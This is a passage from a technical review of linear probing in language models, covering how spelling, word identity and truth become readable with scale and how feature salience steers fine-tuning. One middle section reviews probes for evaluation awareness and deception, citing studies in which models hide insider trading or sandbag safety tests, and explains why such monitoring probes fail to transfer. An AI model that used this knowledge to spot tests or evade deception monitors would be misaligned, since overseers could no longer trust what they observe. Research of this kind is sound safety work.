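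| | Cue's error | Truth's error minus the cue's | Truth's error divided by the cue's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 0.02 | 0.16 | 9 |
| Largest model, if the cue fades | 0.05 | 0.006 | 1.1 |
| Largest model, if the cue stays level | 0.02 | 0.036 | 2.8 |
| Largest model, if both improve | 0.002 | 0.054 | 28 |

The difference shrinks in every case, but the ratio grows if the cue improves faster than truth does. Most evidence suggests that surface features stay about as easy to read, or become easier, as models grow. However, they fade from early layers to late ones, and at least one fades during pre-training.

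### Letters at the word's own tokens

Spelling is an unusual surface feature because it is not directly present in a language model's input. The model receives "cat" as a token, not as three letters, so it has to learn the spelling during pre-training.

Acharya and colleagues made the most careful measurements of spelling across model sizes, using 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They probed for eleven properties, including a word's first letter, last letter, most frequent letter and length. To measure what a model stores about a word regardless of the task, they probed the activations at the word's tokens in a sentence that contains no task, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, these activations depend only on the word and the two words before it. No word appeared in both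 the probes' training and test data.

A probe can guess many letters correctly without access to a word's spelling. A predictor given only a word's length and its unordered set of letters identified the last letter correctly 55% of the time, compared with about 15% for always guessing the most common answer. Acharya and colleagues therefore counted only accuracy above this baseline. Probes at the word's tokens beat the baseline in all 16 models, by an average of 31 percentage points for the last letter, 51 for the first and 17 for the most frequent. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embedding, the vector that represents a token at the input to the first layer.

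The signal did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066), −0.16 for the first and −0.05 for the most frequent. This is limited evidence for a flat trend, because with only 16 models the 95% confidence interval for the last letter is roughly −0.03 to 0.78, which is consistent with a substantial rise. The first letter had little room to improve, because the better of the two methods for reading it was already about 97% accurate on average.

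Older work did find that a surface feature was easier to detect in larger models. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained classifiers to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, was 93.7 for GPT-J, 84.3 for the smaller GPT-2, and about 50 for random embeddings. They concluded that larger models trained on more text do better, though these models also differ in their training data.

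Their classifiers were small neural networks rather than linear probes, so larger models might store more spelling without making it more linearly accessible. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could not extract letters from token embeddings at all, whereas Acharya and colleagues' linear probes recovered much of the spelling from them. The results may differ partly because Acharya and colleagues kept test words out of the training data but not the tokens that make up those words. If a test word ends in the token "ing", the probe may have predicted the final "g" by recognizing a token it had seen in other words, rather than by extracting the spelling from the embedding.

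A probe can also infer a word's letters from its part of speech. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. A model that represents parts of speech more clearly could therefore seem to represent spelling more clearly too.

### Letters at the end of a question

Acharya and colleagues also probed the last position of prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". Accuracy above the floor rose with model size at that position, with a correlation of 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent letter, but stayed flat or fell at the end of the neutral sentence, which doesn't ask about letters.

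The table shows how much the question's advantage over the neutral sentence grew with each tenfold increase in parameters. A value of 0.10 means ten percentage points. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Property in the question | All layers | Second half of the layers | First quarter of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 0.126 | 0.162 | −0.014 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.192 | 0.202 | −0.003 |
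| Letter at a given position | 0.140 | 0.138 | −0.011 |
| Letter before a given letter | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.004 |

Probe accuracy for the last letter grows by about 17 points from the smallest model to the largest, and all of the growth is in the later layers. In the first quarter of the network, accuracy averages 0.75 at every model size, possibly because attention copies the spelling from the word to the position next to it.

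The later layers of large models do more than copy what a linear probe can read at the word's tokens. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe's accuracy on the last letter was 31 points above the floor at the word and 26 at the end of the question. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was 34 points above the floor at the word and 43 at the end of the question. The larger model might combine information from several tokens, recompute the letter, or make existing information easier for a linear probe to read. Acharya and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

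Most of the gain depends on the question being about the probed property. About 70% of the gain for the last letter appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter, while a different question about the same word contributed only 8%. The result for word length depended even more on the question. Probes for length beat the floor by only 0.3 points at the word's last token, but by 38 points at the end of a question about length that followed three worked examples.

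Not every property of spelling follows this pattern. Probes for how often a letter occurs in a word initially scored above the floor in only 2 of the 16 models, because long words tended to have high counts and a probe could do little better than guess from length and letters. Acharya and colleagues rebuilt the test so that length, repeated letters and the letter being counted no longer predicted the count. Probes then scored above the floor in at least 14 models, but the effect of the question did not grow significantly with model size.

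These results matter for fine-tuning because a model produces its answer from the last position, where a cue that is easy to read at a word's own tokens may be missing. When the neutral sentence followed three others, probes at its end predicted the last letter no better than the floor. But fine-tuning can teach a model to bring a cue to the last position, and larger models may learn this more easily, since they already do it better when a prompt requires it.

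### Word identity and inflection

A word's identity is closer to the kind of cue that misled BERT in Niven and Kao's experiment. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes at each word's last token in 25 models, from early ones such as BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. One probe predicted the word's dictionary form, so that "walk" and "walked" had the same label. Another predicted its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The table gives their accuracy on English text at five depths:

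| Feature and model | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity, GPT-2 Small (0.12B) | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
| Word identity, GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.906 | 0.827 | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.609 |
| Word identity, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.599 |
| Word identity, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |
| Inflection, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.930 |
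| Inflection, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.958 |

Word identity is harder to decode at the end of every model than at the start, but it is easier to decode in the larger model at every depth. The same is true of the two sizes of BERT. Decoding accuracy for inflection hardly changes with depth or size, though it is already so close to its maximum that it could not improve much.

Wu and Wei measured truth in the same two Qwen2.5 models, which allows a rough comparison. Halfway through the layers, the error for word identity fell from 0.390 in the smaller model to 0.231 in the larger one, a drop of 41%. Wu and Wei's size law gives a drop of about 30% in the error for truth. So the error for truth does not seem to fall faster, proportionally, than the error for word identity. But the two errors are on different scales, because word identity is scored by accuracy over a great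 many words and truth by AUROC on a yes-or-no question.

The rise in accuracy for word identity could also come from the probe, which has about twice as many weights for GPT-2 XL as for GPT-2 Small and may therefore memorize better. Between the two models, Li and Subramani found that accuracy at the last layer rose by 0.079 for word identity and by 0.065 for control tasks with random labels. Projecting both models' activations down to the same number of dimensions would help show whether the larger model represents word forms more clearly or the probe memorizes better.

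*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested probes for relations such as opposites and synonyms, with random labels as controls. Accuracy rose from Pythia to GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 for both the relations and the controls, although it stayed higher for most of the relations. It is therefore risky to take better probe scores in larger models as a sign that only meaningful features improve.

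Probe accuracy can differ more between model families than between model sizes. At the start of the network, the probe for word identity was 98% accurate in Pythia-6.9B but 86% accurate in Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size.

### Training makes word identity harder to read

The best evidence that a surface feature can fade comes from tracking individual models through pre-training. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B and found that word identity became harder to read during training, especially in later layers. Inflection was easy to read early in training, and this changed little afterward.

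Ravfogel and colleagues' truth probe for Pythia-6.9B improved over roughly the same period, so training seems to make truth more accessible relative to word identity in a model of fixed size. Some of this shift is expected, because a model that has barely begun training passes its input along almost unchanged, and its activations therefore encode little besides the identity of the input token.

The opposite effects of size and training complicate comparisons between models of different generations. A recent large model has usually been trained on far more text than an old small one, so word identity could look equally accessible in both even if size alone makes it more accessible. Comparing the two Qwen2.5 models avoids this problem because both were trained on 18 trillion tokens.

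### Broader surveys of linguistic features

Holmes, a 2024 benchmark by Waldis and colleagues, draws on more than 200 probing datasets for morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. Among the more than 50 language models tested, larger ones tended to score higher, but architecture and instruction tuning also affected scores considerably, particularly for morphology and syntax. This suggests that scores on both surface and abstract features improve with scale, although a general correlation with size does not show which improve faster.

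Holmes reads only the last layer, which may be a poor place to compare features. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that middle layers consistently outperformed the last one across 32 tasks that use a model's activations to represent texts. Reading only the last layer may also exaggerate the effect of model size, as it did for truth in Wu and Wei's data.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons a linear probe needs to read a feature. They trained probes for more than 100 features on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and lowered the limit on how many neurons a probe could use from 256 to 1. In larger models, probes needed fewer neurons to read facts about people and the programming language of a piece of code. The number needed for parts of speech and compound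 words such as "social security" changed little with model size. For some of the simplest features of plain text, probes needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

Their explanation for this last result is that larger models split coarse features into finer ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Suppose these three kinds are equally common and each neuron detects its own kind perfectly. A probe limited to one neuron finds a third of the capitalized words and makes no false detections, so its F1 score is 0.5, compared with 1 in the small model. A probe that can use three neurons scores 1 in both models. Simple text features may therefore become less concentrated in single neurons without becoming less linearly accessible.

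Large models also seem to depend less on single neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off one neuron that responds to French, loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

### Less influence is not less accessibility

Some recent studies conclude that form, such as word order, matters less in larger models, but they don't measure whether a probe can read form. A model can rely less on word order and still represent it just as clearly. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) tests how well GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of various sizes predict "impossible languages", which are ordinary text altered in ways not found in any human language. Larger models learned these languages better. The paper attributes this to larger models relying less on sentence structure and more on meaning, with the higher layers encoding meaning more strongly.

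*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares Serbian sentences written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In larger Gemma models, the representations of the same sentence in the two scripts were more similar, while those of unrelated sentences were less similar. Script therefore had less influence on the representation as a whole. This is closer to a loss of salience than of accessibility, since a small difference between the representations could be enough for a probe to tell the scripts apart.

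In the same models, the similarity between a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other stayed at about 0.47 to 0.49 at every size. The paper suggests that larger models became better at ignoring the script but more sensitive to exact word choice, and that these effects cancelled out. If so, surface features do not all change in the same direction as models grow.

### Which outcome fits each layer, and what is still missing

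In the earliest layers, linear probes seem to read spelling and inflection about as well in small models as in large ones, and word identity somewhat better in large ones. In the middle layers, word identity still becomes easier to read with size, and inflection is close to the ceiling. In late layers, word identity is harder to read than in early ones but still easier in larger models, and letters become easier to read with size only when the prompt asks about them. No surface feature becomes clearly harder to read as models grow in any of these layers. Stored spelling best fits the idea that surface cues stay level while abstract features catch up, whereas word identity better fits the idea that both improve.

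Nobody seems to have measured truth and a surface cue with the same type of probe, at the same position, in the same models at several sizes. Position matters because most evidence on surface features comes from a word's own tokens, while researchers usually probe for truth at the end of a text. For a fair comparison, information about a cue, such as whether a statement contains "not", would have to reach the end too. Researchers could fill this gap by adding the cue to a balanced set of statements and probing for both features in all seven Qwen2.5 models.

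Some suitable data may already exist. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) trained linear probes for surface and higher-order features of sentences. They probed the last token at every layer of three OPT models (125 million to 13 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion). They wanted to explain why middle layers best predict brain activity, so they compared layers rather than model sizes. Plotting the same scores against model size would show whether sentence-level surface features become less, equally or more linearly accessible as models grow, although these probes did not test for truth.

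## Features whose readability does not rise steadily with size

Probes for truth and for most surface features improve or hold steady as models grow, but probes for whether a prompt is a test and for whether the model is deceiving its user give irregular or even falling scores. Researchers worry about a model's ability to tell tests from genuine requests, called evaluation awareness, because a model could behave well only when it recognizes a test. Much of the irregularity seems to come from the examples researchers use to train the probes rather than from the models.

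### A probe for being tested

Most of the evidence on evaluation awareness and size relies on one recipe, from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote questions such as whether the model knows that it is undergoing an evaluation, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", and made two versions of each that differ only in the answer letter. The probe's direction v is the average activation at the answer letter in the "test" versions minus the average in the "deployment" versions, as in a mass-mean probe. The score of a new prompt x with T tokens is

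s(x) = (1/T) Σₜ v · hₜ

where hₜ is the activation at token t. They tested the probe on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels prompts as coming from testing or from deployment. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. The probe therefore detected more than those two cues, though the two kinds of prompt could differ in many other ways.

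The recipe finds a direction at one token, where the model is giving an answer about itself, but then averages the projection over every token of a prompt, even though the prompt may not call for such an answer. The choice of tokens can change the sign of a score. If the last token of a four-token prompt has a projection of 2 and the others have −1, the last-token score is 2 but the average is −0.25.

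In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found directions from 16 pairs of prompts that tell the model it is talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, the last-token score had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and fell to around chance in later ones. When scores were averaged over tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt.

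### A power law and its exceptions

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, so 0.2 counted as much as 0.8. This distance grew with model size. They called the trend a power law, but they based this on a smoothed line through the points and did not fit an exponent.

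The main analysis also covered few model sizes within each family. Only Gemma 3 had more than two, and its largest model did not fit the family's pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of this analysis, partly because earlier work suggested they had been trained on benchmark data. In the appendix, the Qwen scores do not rise with size.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same recipe on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Depth in the table is the best layer's number, counting from 1, divided by the model's number of layers. The final column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, where guessing would score 0.5.

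| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy of model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
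| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain these patterns. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the drop from the 3B to the 7B Qwen model is about three times the standard error of the difference. The drop in Gemma 2 is even larger. The 27B Gemma model's score may reflect almost no signal, because the best of 46 useless probes would reach about 0.56 by chance if their scores were independent.

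Chaudhary and colleagues' results conflict with Manek's less than their conclusions do. Qwen 2.5 is the only model family both studied, and neither found a steady rise with size there. Both studies have the mismatch between one token and all tokens, so it cannot explain their disagreement, but it limits what either result shows. Manek notes that, because of it, a high score cannot be read as "more test-like" or "more deployment-like".

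The case for leaving out Qwen also looks weak. The earlier evidence of contamination came from mathematics benchmarks, so Manek checked SAD directly. Given the first 60% of a question, no model produced a continuation much like the real one, and Qwen did no better than the others. The SAD prompts were also less predictable to all the models than similar text, whereas memorized prompts should be more predictable. These checks cannot rule out that a model was trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general.

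*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a larger replication covering about 35 models, also found no steady rise. Its scores for the tuned Llama 3.2 models, 0.860 at 1B and 0.696 at 3B, are very close to Manek's. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the best AUROC rose from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. In the base models, it rose from 0.761 to 0.773 and then fell to 0.696. Chaudhary and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so the rise they saw within Gemma 3 may depend on tuning as well as size.

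The models' own answers show a slightly clearer trend with size. When Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Within a model family, instruction tuning raised AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17. Models that did well on this task did not tend to have higher probe scores (correlation −0.11), so probe scores are a poor predictor of which models will recognize a test.

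### Why the best layer moves

In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, Manek found the best layer late in small models and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that small models may rely on surface cues that become linearly readable only after much processing, while large models represent the test context more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt available early. The opposite reading is that individual words make the answer readable in the early layers of large models.

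The method supports the second interpretation, at least for Qwen. Manek reads each layer before its attention step. The 14B model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 corresponds to the first. If so, the probe reads the token embeddings, before any information has moved between positions. The activation at the answer letter then depends only on which letter it is, and the probe's direction must be the difference between the embeddings of "A" and "B". A prompt's score would depend only on its tokens. An AUROC of 0.754 would be evidence that test and deployment prompts in SAD use different words, but not that the model represents being tested.

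The 32B model's best layer is the second of 64, where Chaudhary and colleagues also found it. Even if the numbering is off by one, a single layer can do little of the computation needed for an abstract judgement about a whole prompt. In Wu and Wei's data, by contrast, the best layer for truth was at least 64% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model.

The location of the best layer is also unstable. Manek found it next to the end of Gemma-2-9B, while Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4 in both versions of that model. When they turned on reasoning mode in Qwen3-14B, which leaves the parameters unchanged, the best layer moved from 33 to 6, but the AUROC hardly changed (0.684 to 0.696). When two distant layers score almost equally well, a small change can make either one the best, so a shift in the best layer does not necessarily mean that the model has reorganized how it represents the feature.

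Testing a word-only classifier on the same SAD prompts would help to settle the question.

### Test or benchmark format?

Many tests have numbered options, a fixed layout and a neutral tone, so a probe can separate them from ordinary chat without any information about their purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separately varied the format and purpose of prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The structured tests were questions from three benchmarks, and the casual tests were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The casual deployment prompts were real user requests, and an AI model rewrote some of these as benchmark questions to make the structured deployment prompts.

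The table shows the percentage of each kind that a probe at layer 24 classified as a test. The standard probe was trained only on structured tests and casual requests, while the balanced probe was trained on all four kinds.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Structured tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

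The standard probe clearly relied on format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout rather than the formality. The balanced probe's success is harder to interpret because it was tested on new prompts from the same four sources. It may have learned to recognize the dialogue benchmark and the AI model's rewriting style instead of a prompt's purpose.

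Nguyen and colleagues' recipe avoids this problem in training because its paired texts have the same format, but a difference in format between the two classes of test prompts can still affect the score. Nayan and colleagues therefore tried the recipe on Devbunova's prompts with ten Gemma models. The best AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the models and again showed no steady trend with size. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models it was 0.745 at 1B, 0.673 at 4B and 0.728 at 12B.

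A model may have the information even when the recipe gives a low score. Nayan and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe directly on SAD prompts. It had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on new SAD prompts, even with added text that cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers from 0.575 to 0.338. The answer-letter direction had reached only 0.707 in the same instruction-tuned model. A linear probe can therefore separate the two classes easily, although the difference between them may consist largely of wording and topic. The earlier differences between model sizes are differences in how well a direction from 203 artificial questions transfers to SAD.

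### Deception probes

Deception is more specific than falsehood, because a model can be wrong without deceiving anyone. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, trained several kinds of deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested the probes on transcripts in which a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety test (sandbagging). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression best distinguished deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Because this result comes from a single model, it doesn't show how the readability of deception changes with size.

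*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used system prompts to instruct each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and probed the last token of the response. On new examples of the same kind, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. When Kumar changed the style to one of eight others, such as pirate talk, slang or Shakespearean English, the same probes' mean AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, in the 27B model.

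The inverse trend with model size came from the probes' narrow training data. When Kumar added four of the styles to that data and left the models unchanged, the probes' mean AUROC on the other four was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The larger model may have contained more shortcuts for the probe to use that worked only in the original style. Kumar retrained the probes at only two sizes, and both scores are too close to the maximum of 1 to show whether size helps.

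The ranking of sizes also depends on how much of the activation a probe may use. Kumar limited some probes to the directions along which the activations varied most:

| Directions used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Deception is clearly easiest to read in the 12B model when using one direction, but that model ranks third when using five. So deception is readable at every size, but it is not the most prominent difference between responses.

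Even the successful probes may be detecting an instruction to lie rather than deception, because the labels came from the system prompts. In 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive, the model may have given a correct answer despite the instruction.

Another test in 2026 ran Apollo Research's transcripts through five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but a mean of 0.468 on the other datasets. Deception in role-playing dialogues became easier to read with size, as the within-dataset AUROC rose from 0.863 in the 1B Llama model to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B. Transfer to sandbagging did not improve, and the same probes scored 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157 on it.

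The rankings on sandbagging were therefore backwards. Reversing the 8B probe would give 0.843, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled sandbagging examples. The difference in format may explain the backwards rankings, since the role-playing data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging were almost perfect within that dataset even at 1B, which also suggests they picked up a surface cue. The 70B model had written all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's deception, not their own.

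### Separating the model from the probe's data

Other work points to the training data as a major cause of poor transfer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of a deception probe's performance to the instructions the model received during probe training. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that probes put heavy weight on directions that seem to encode surface features of their training set. An AI judge picked out directions that seemed to encode deception more abstractly. Probes limited to those directions closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable choice of directions on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

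The style failures in Gemma 3 came from the probe's data, since better examples fixed them in the same models. The standard probe's confusion of format with purpose in Llama-3.1-8B also came from its data, though it is unclear what the balanced probe learned instead. Probes can also fail because of how they combine tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing misuse probes generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, and they designed new probes that handled the change.

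Some differences in readability come from the model itself. Heidari and colleagues used the same 16 pairs to probe OLMo-3 before and after instruction tuning, and the probes separated tests from real use better after the first round of tuning. Since the probing recipe and the number of parameters stayed the same, tuning must have changed the activations. It also changed the probe's direction, with a cosine between the directions before and after of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

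The irregular trend in Qwen 2.5, the decline in Gemma 2 and the reversal between role-play and sandbagging could come from either source. For deception, Kumar showed that reading the wrong layer did not cause the poor transfer between datasets in the 12B and 27B models, but the models may still have a shared direction. More flexible detectors also transfer poorly. When Anthropic fine-tuned open models to say whether they had lied, AUROC reached 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others. These detectors can use nonlinear information, so the linearity of probes is probably not the only obstacle.

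To tell the two sources apart, researchers could train probes at every model size in a family, using several datasets with varied formats and styles, and test them on a held-out dataset. If the irregular trends disappeared, the cause would be the data used to train the original probes. If some sizes still did worse no matter how varied the training data was, the models themselves would be the more likely cause.

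## How accessibility shapes what fine-tuning learns

A short calculation shows that when two rules fit the training data equally well, the salience of their features can determine which rule a model learns. Experiments with language models support the broader idea that fine-tuned models rely more on features that were easier to extract before fine-tuning. But most of this evidence is correlational, and some models don't use features that a probe can extract almost perfectly.

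### Two features and a linear head

Let t stand for the intended feature and s for the surface cue, each with the value 1 or −1. Suppose that a model's activation is

h = aₜtu + aₛsv

where u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The numbers aₜ and aₛ measure salience, as the distance each feature moves the activation from its average.

A developer freezes the model and trains only a linear head, which answers 1 if w · h is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the training data, the label y always equals both t and s. The weights w start at zero, and each example pushes them along yh. Since yt = ys = 1, every example pushes them in the same direction:

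yh = aₜu + aₛv

However long training lasts, w is this vector multiplied by some positive number c. On a new input where the features disagree, with t = 1 and s = −1, the score is

w · h = c(aₜ² − aₛ²)

so the more salient feature determines the answer. If the saliences are 1 for the intended feature and 2 for the cue, the score is −3c and the cue wins. If the intended feature's salience is 3 in a larger model and the cue's is still 2, the score is 5c and the intended feature wins. A probe would have an AUROC of 1 for both features in both models, so probe scores could not predict the change.

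The same thing happens in the earlier table of statements about Paris. Falsity has a salience of 0.5 there and the word "not" has a salience of 1.5, both measured from the average activation. A head trained on the ambiguous statements would therefore learn to flag "not" instead of falsity.

### Noise, counterexamples and full fine-tuning

Real activations also vary for reasons unrelated to either feature. Suppose this noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σₜ along u and σₛ along v. Early in training, the average push on the weights is still along aₜu + aₛv, so the more salient feature wins. With enough data and training, logistic regression also takes the noise into account, and the typical score on a conflicting input becomes proportional to

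aₜ²/σₜ² − aₛ²/σₛ²

For example, suppose the intended feature has salience 1 and noise 0.5, and the cue has salience 2 and noise 2. Probes would read them with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.921. The cue outweighs the intended feature early in training (1 − 4 = −3), but the intended feature outweighs the cue by the end (4 − 1 = 3). So for a linear head, salience should matter most in short training runs and probe accuracy in long ones.

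Counterexamples, in which the cue points to the wrong label, reduce how strongly training favours the cue. If they make up a share p of the training data, the early score on a conflicting input is proportional to aₜ² − (1 − 2p)aₛ². If the intended feature has a salience of 1 and the cue has a salience of 2, the intended feature outweighs the cue early in training only if p is above 37.5%. Without noise, even a few counterexamples eventually make the intended feature outweigh the cue, because the head can't fit them any other way.

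But this can take a long time. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, trained linear classifiers on artificial data in which one feature always determined the label and a simpler cue usually matched it. In one setting, the classifier needed about 3,680 iterations to become perfect when the cue was right 96% of the time, but 306 when it was right half the time. Pre-training sped up learning in a harder setting, where a two-layer network needed 1,953 iterations without it and 857 after the first layer had learned to predict the cue from the other input. Predicting masked words may help language models in a similar way, by turning the context of a cue word into a feature as simple as the word itself.

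Full fine-tuning changes the activations as well as the head. In a simplified network, each feature passes through its own adjustable weight before it reaches the head. As either of the two weights on a feature's path grows, the other grows faster, so the feature's influence rises exponentially at a rate set by its salience. If all weights start at 0.1 and the saliences are again 1 and 2, the intended feature contributes only 0.16 to the score by the time the cue contributes 5. The cue's contribution is then about 32 times as large, compared with 4 times when only the head is trained. Fine-tuning can therefore amplify an initial difference in salience. This fits an older result by Saxe and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), that networks learn features in descending order of the variance they explain in the training data.

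As noted earlier, full fine-tuning can also bring out a feature that was hard for a linear probe to read beforehand.

### Predicting which feature a language model will use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether extractability before fine-tuning predicts which feature a model uses afterwards. They divided examples into four types, which the statements about Paris can illustrate:

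| Type | Paris example | Intended feature (false) | Cue ("not") | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The city of Paris is not in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | The city of Paris is in France. | no | no | yes |
| Cue only | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | no | yes | 0 to 50% of examples |
| Intended only | The city of Paris is in Australia. | yes | no | never |

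The intended feature always determines the label, so the examples with only the cue are counterexamples to predicting the label from the cue. For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues computed the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), using the online description length described earlier. A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature (t) takes fewer bits than the cue (s) and is therefore easier to extract.

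The first experiment trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was whether a sequence contained the number 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors on cue-only sequences once these made up 0.1% of its training data. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect (a ratio of about 0.001), the network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

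For the language models, they built 20 datasets for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one, the intended feature was whether "ever" appeared in a context that allows it, and the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the cue and is ungrammatical. They fine-tuned each model with different shares of counterexamples and recorded the smallest share at which its F1 score exceeded 0.99.

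The higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The difference between the two description lengths predicted the result about as well as the ratio did, and in most cases both did better than the description length of either feature alone. When the intended feature was the easier one to extract, models often learned it with no counterexamples, from data as ambiguous as the Paris statements. BERT and T5 both exceeded 99% accuracy on every intended feature when they learned it in isolation, so an inability to learn these features cannot explain their failures.

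These results are limited evidence about linear accessibility, because Lovering and colleagues let the classifier adjust all of the model's parameters when they measured description length. The ratio therefore compares how easily fine-tuning learns each feature on its own, and it is not very surprising that this predicts what fine-tuning learns when both features are available. Lovering and colleagues also point out that they have not shown that extractability is the cause.

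### The same test with reinforcement learning

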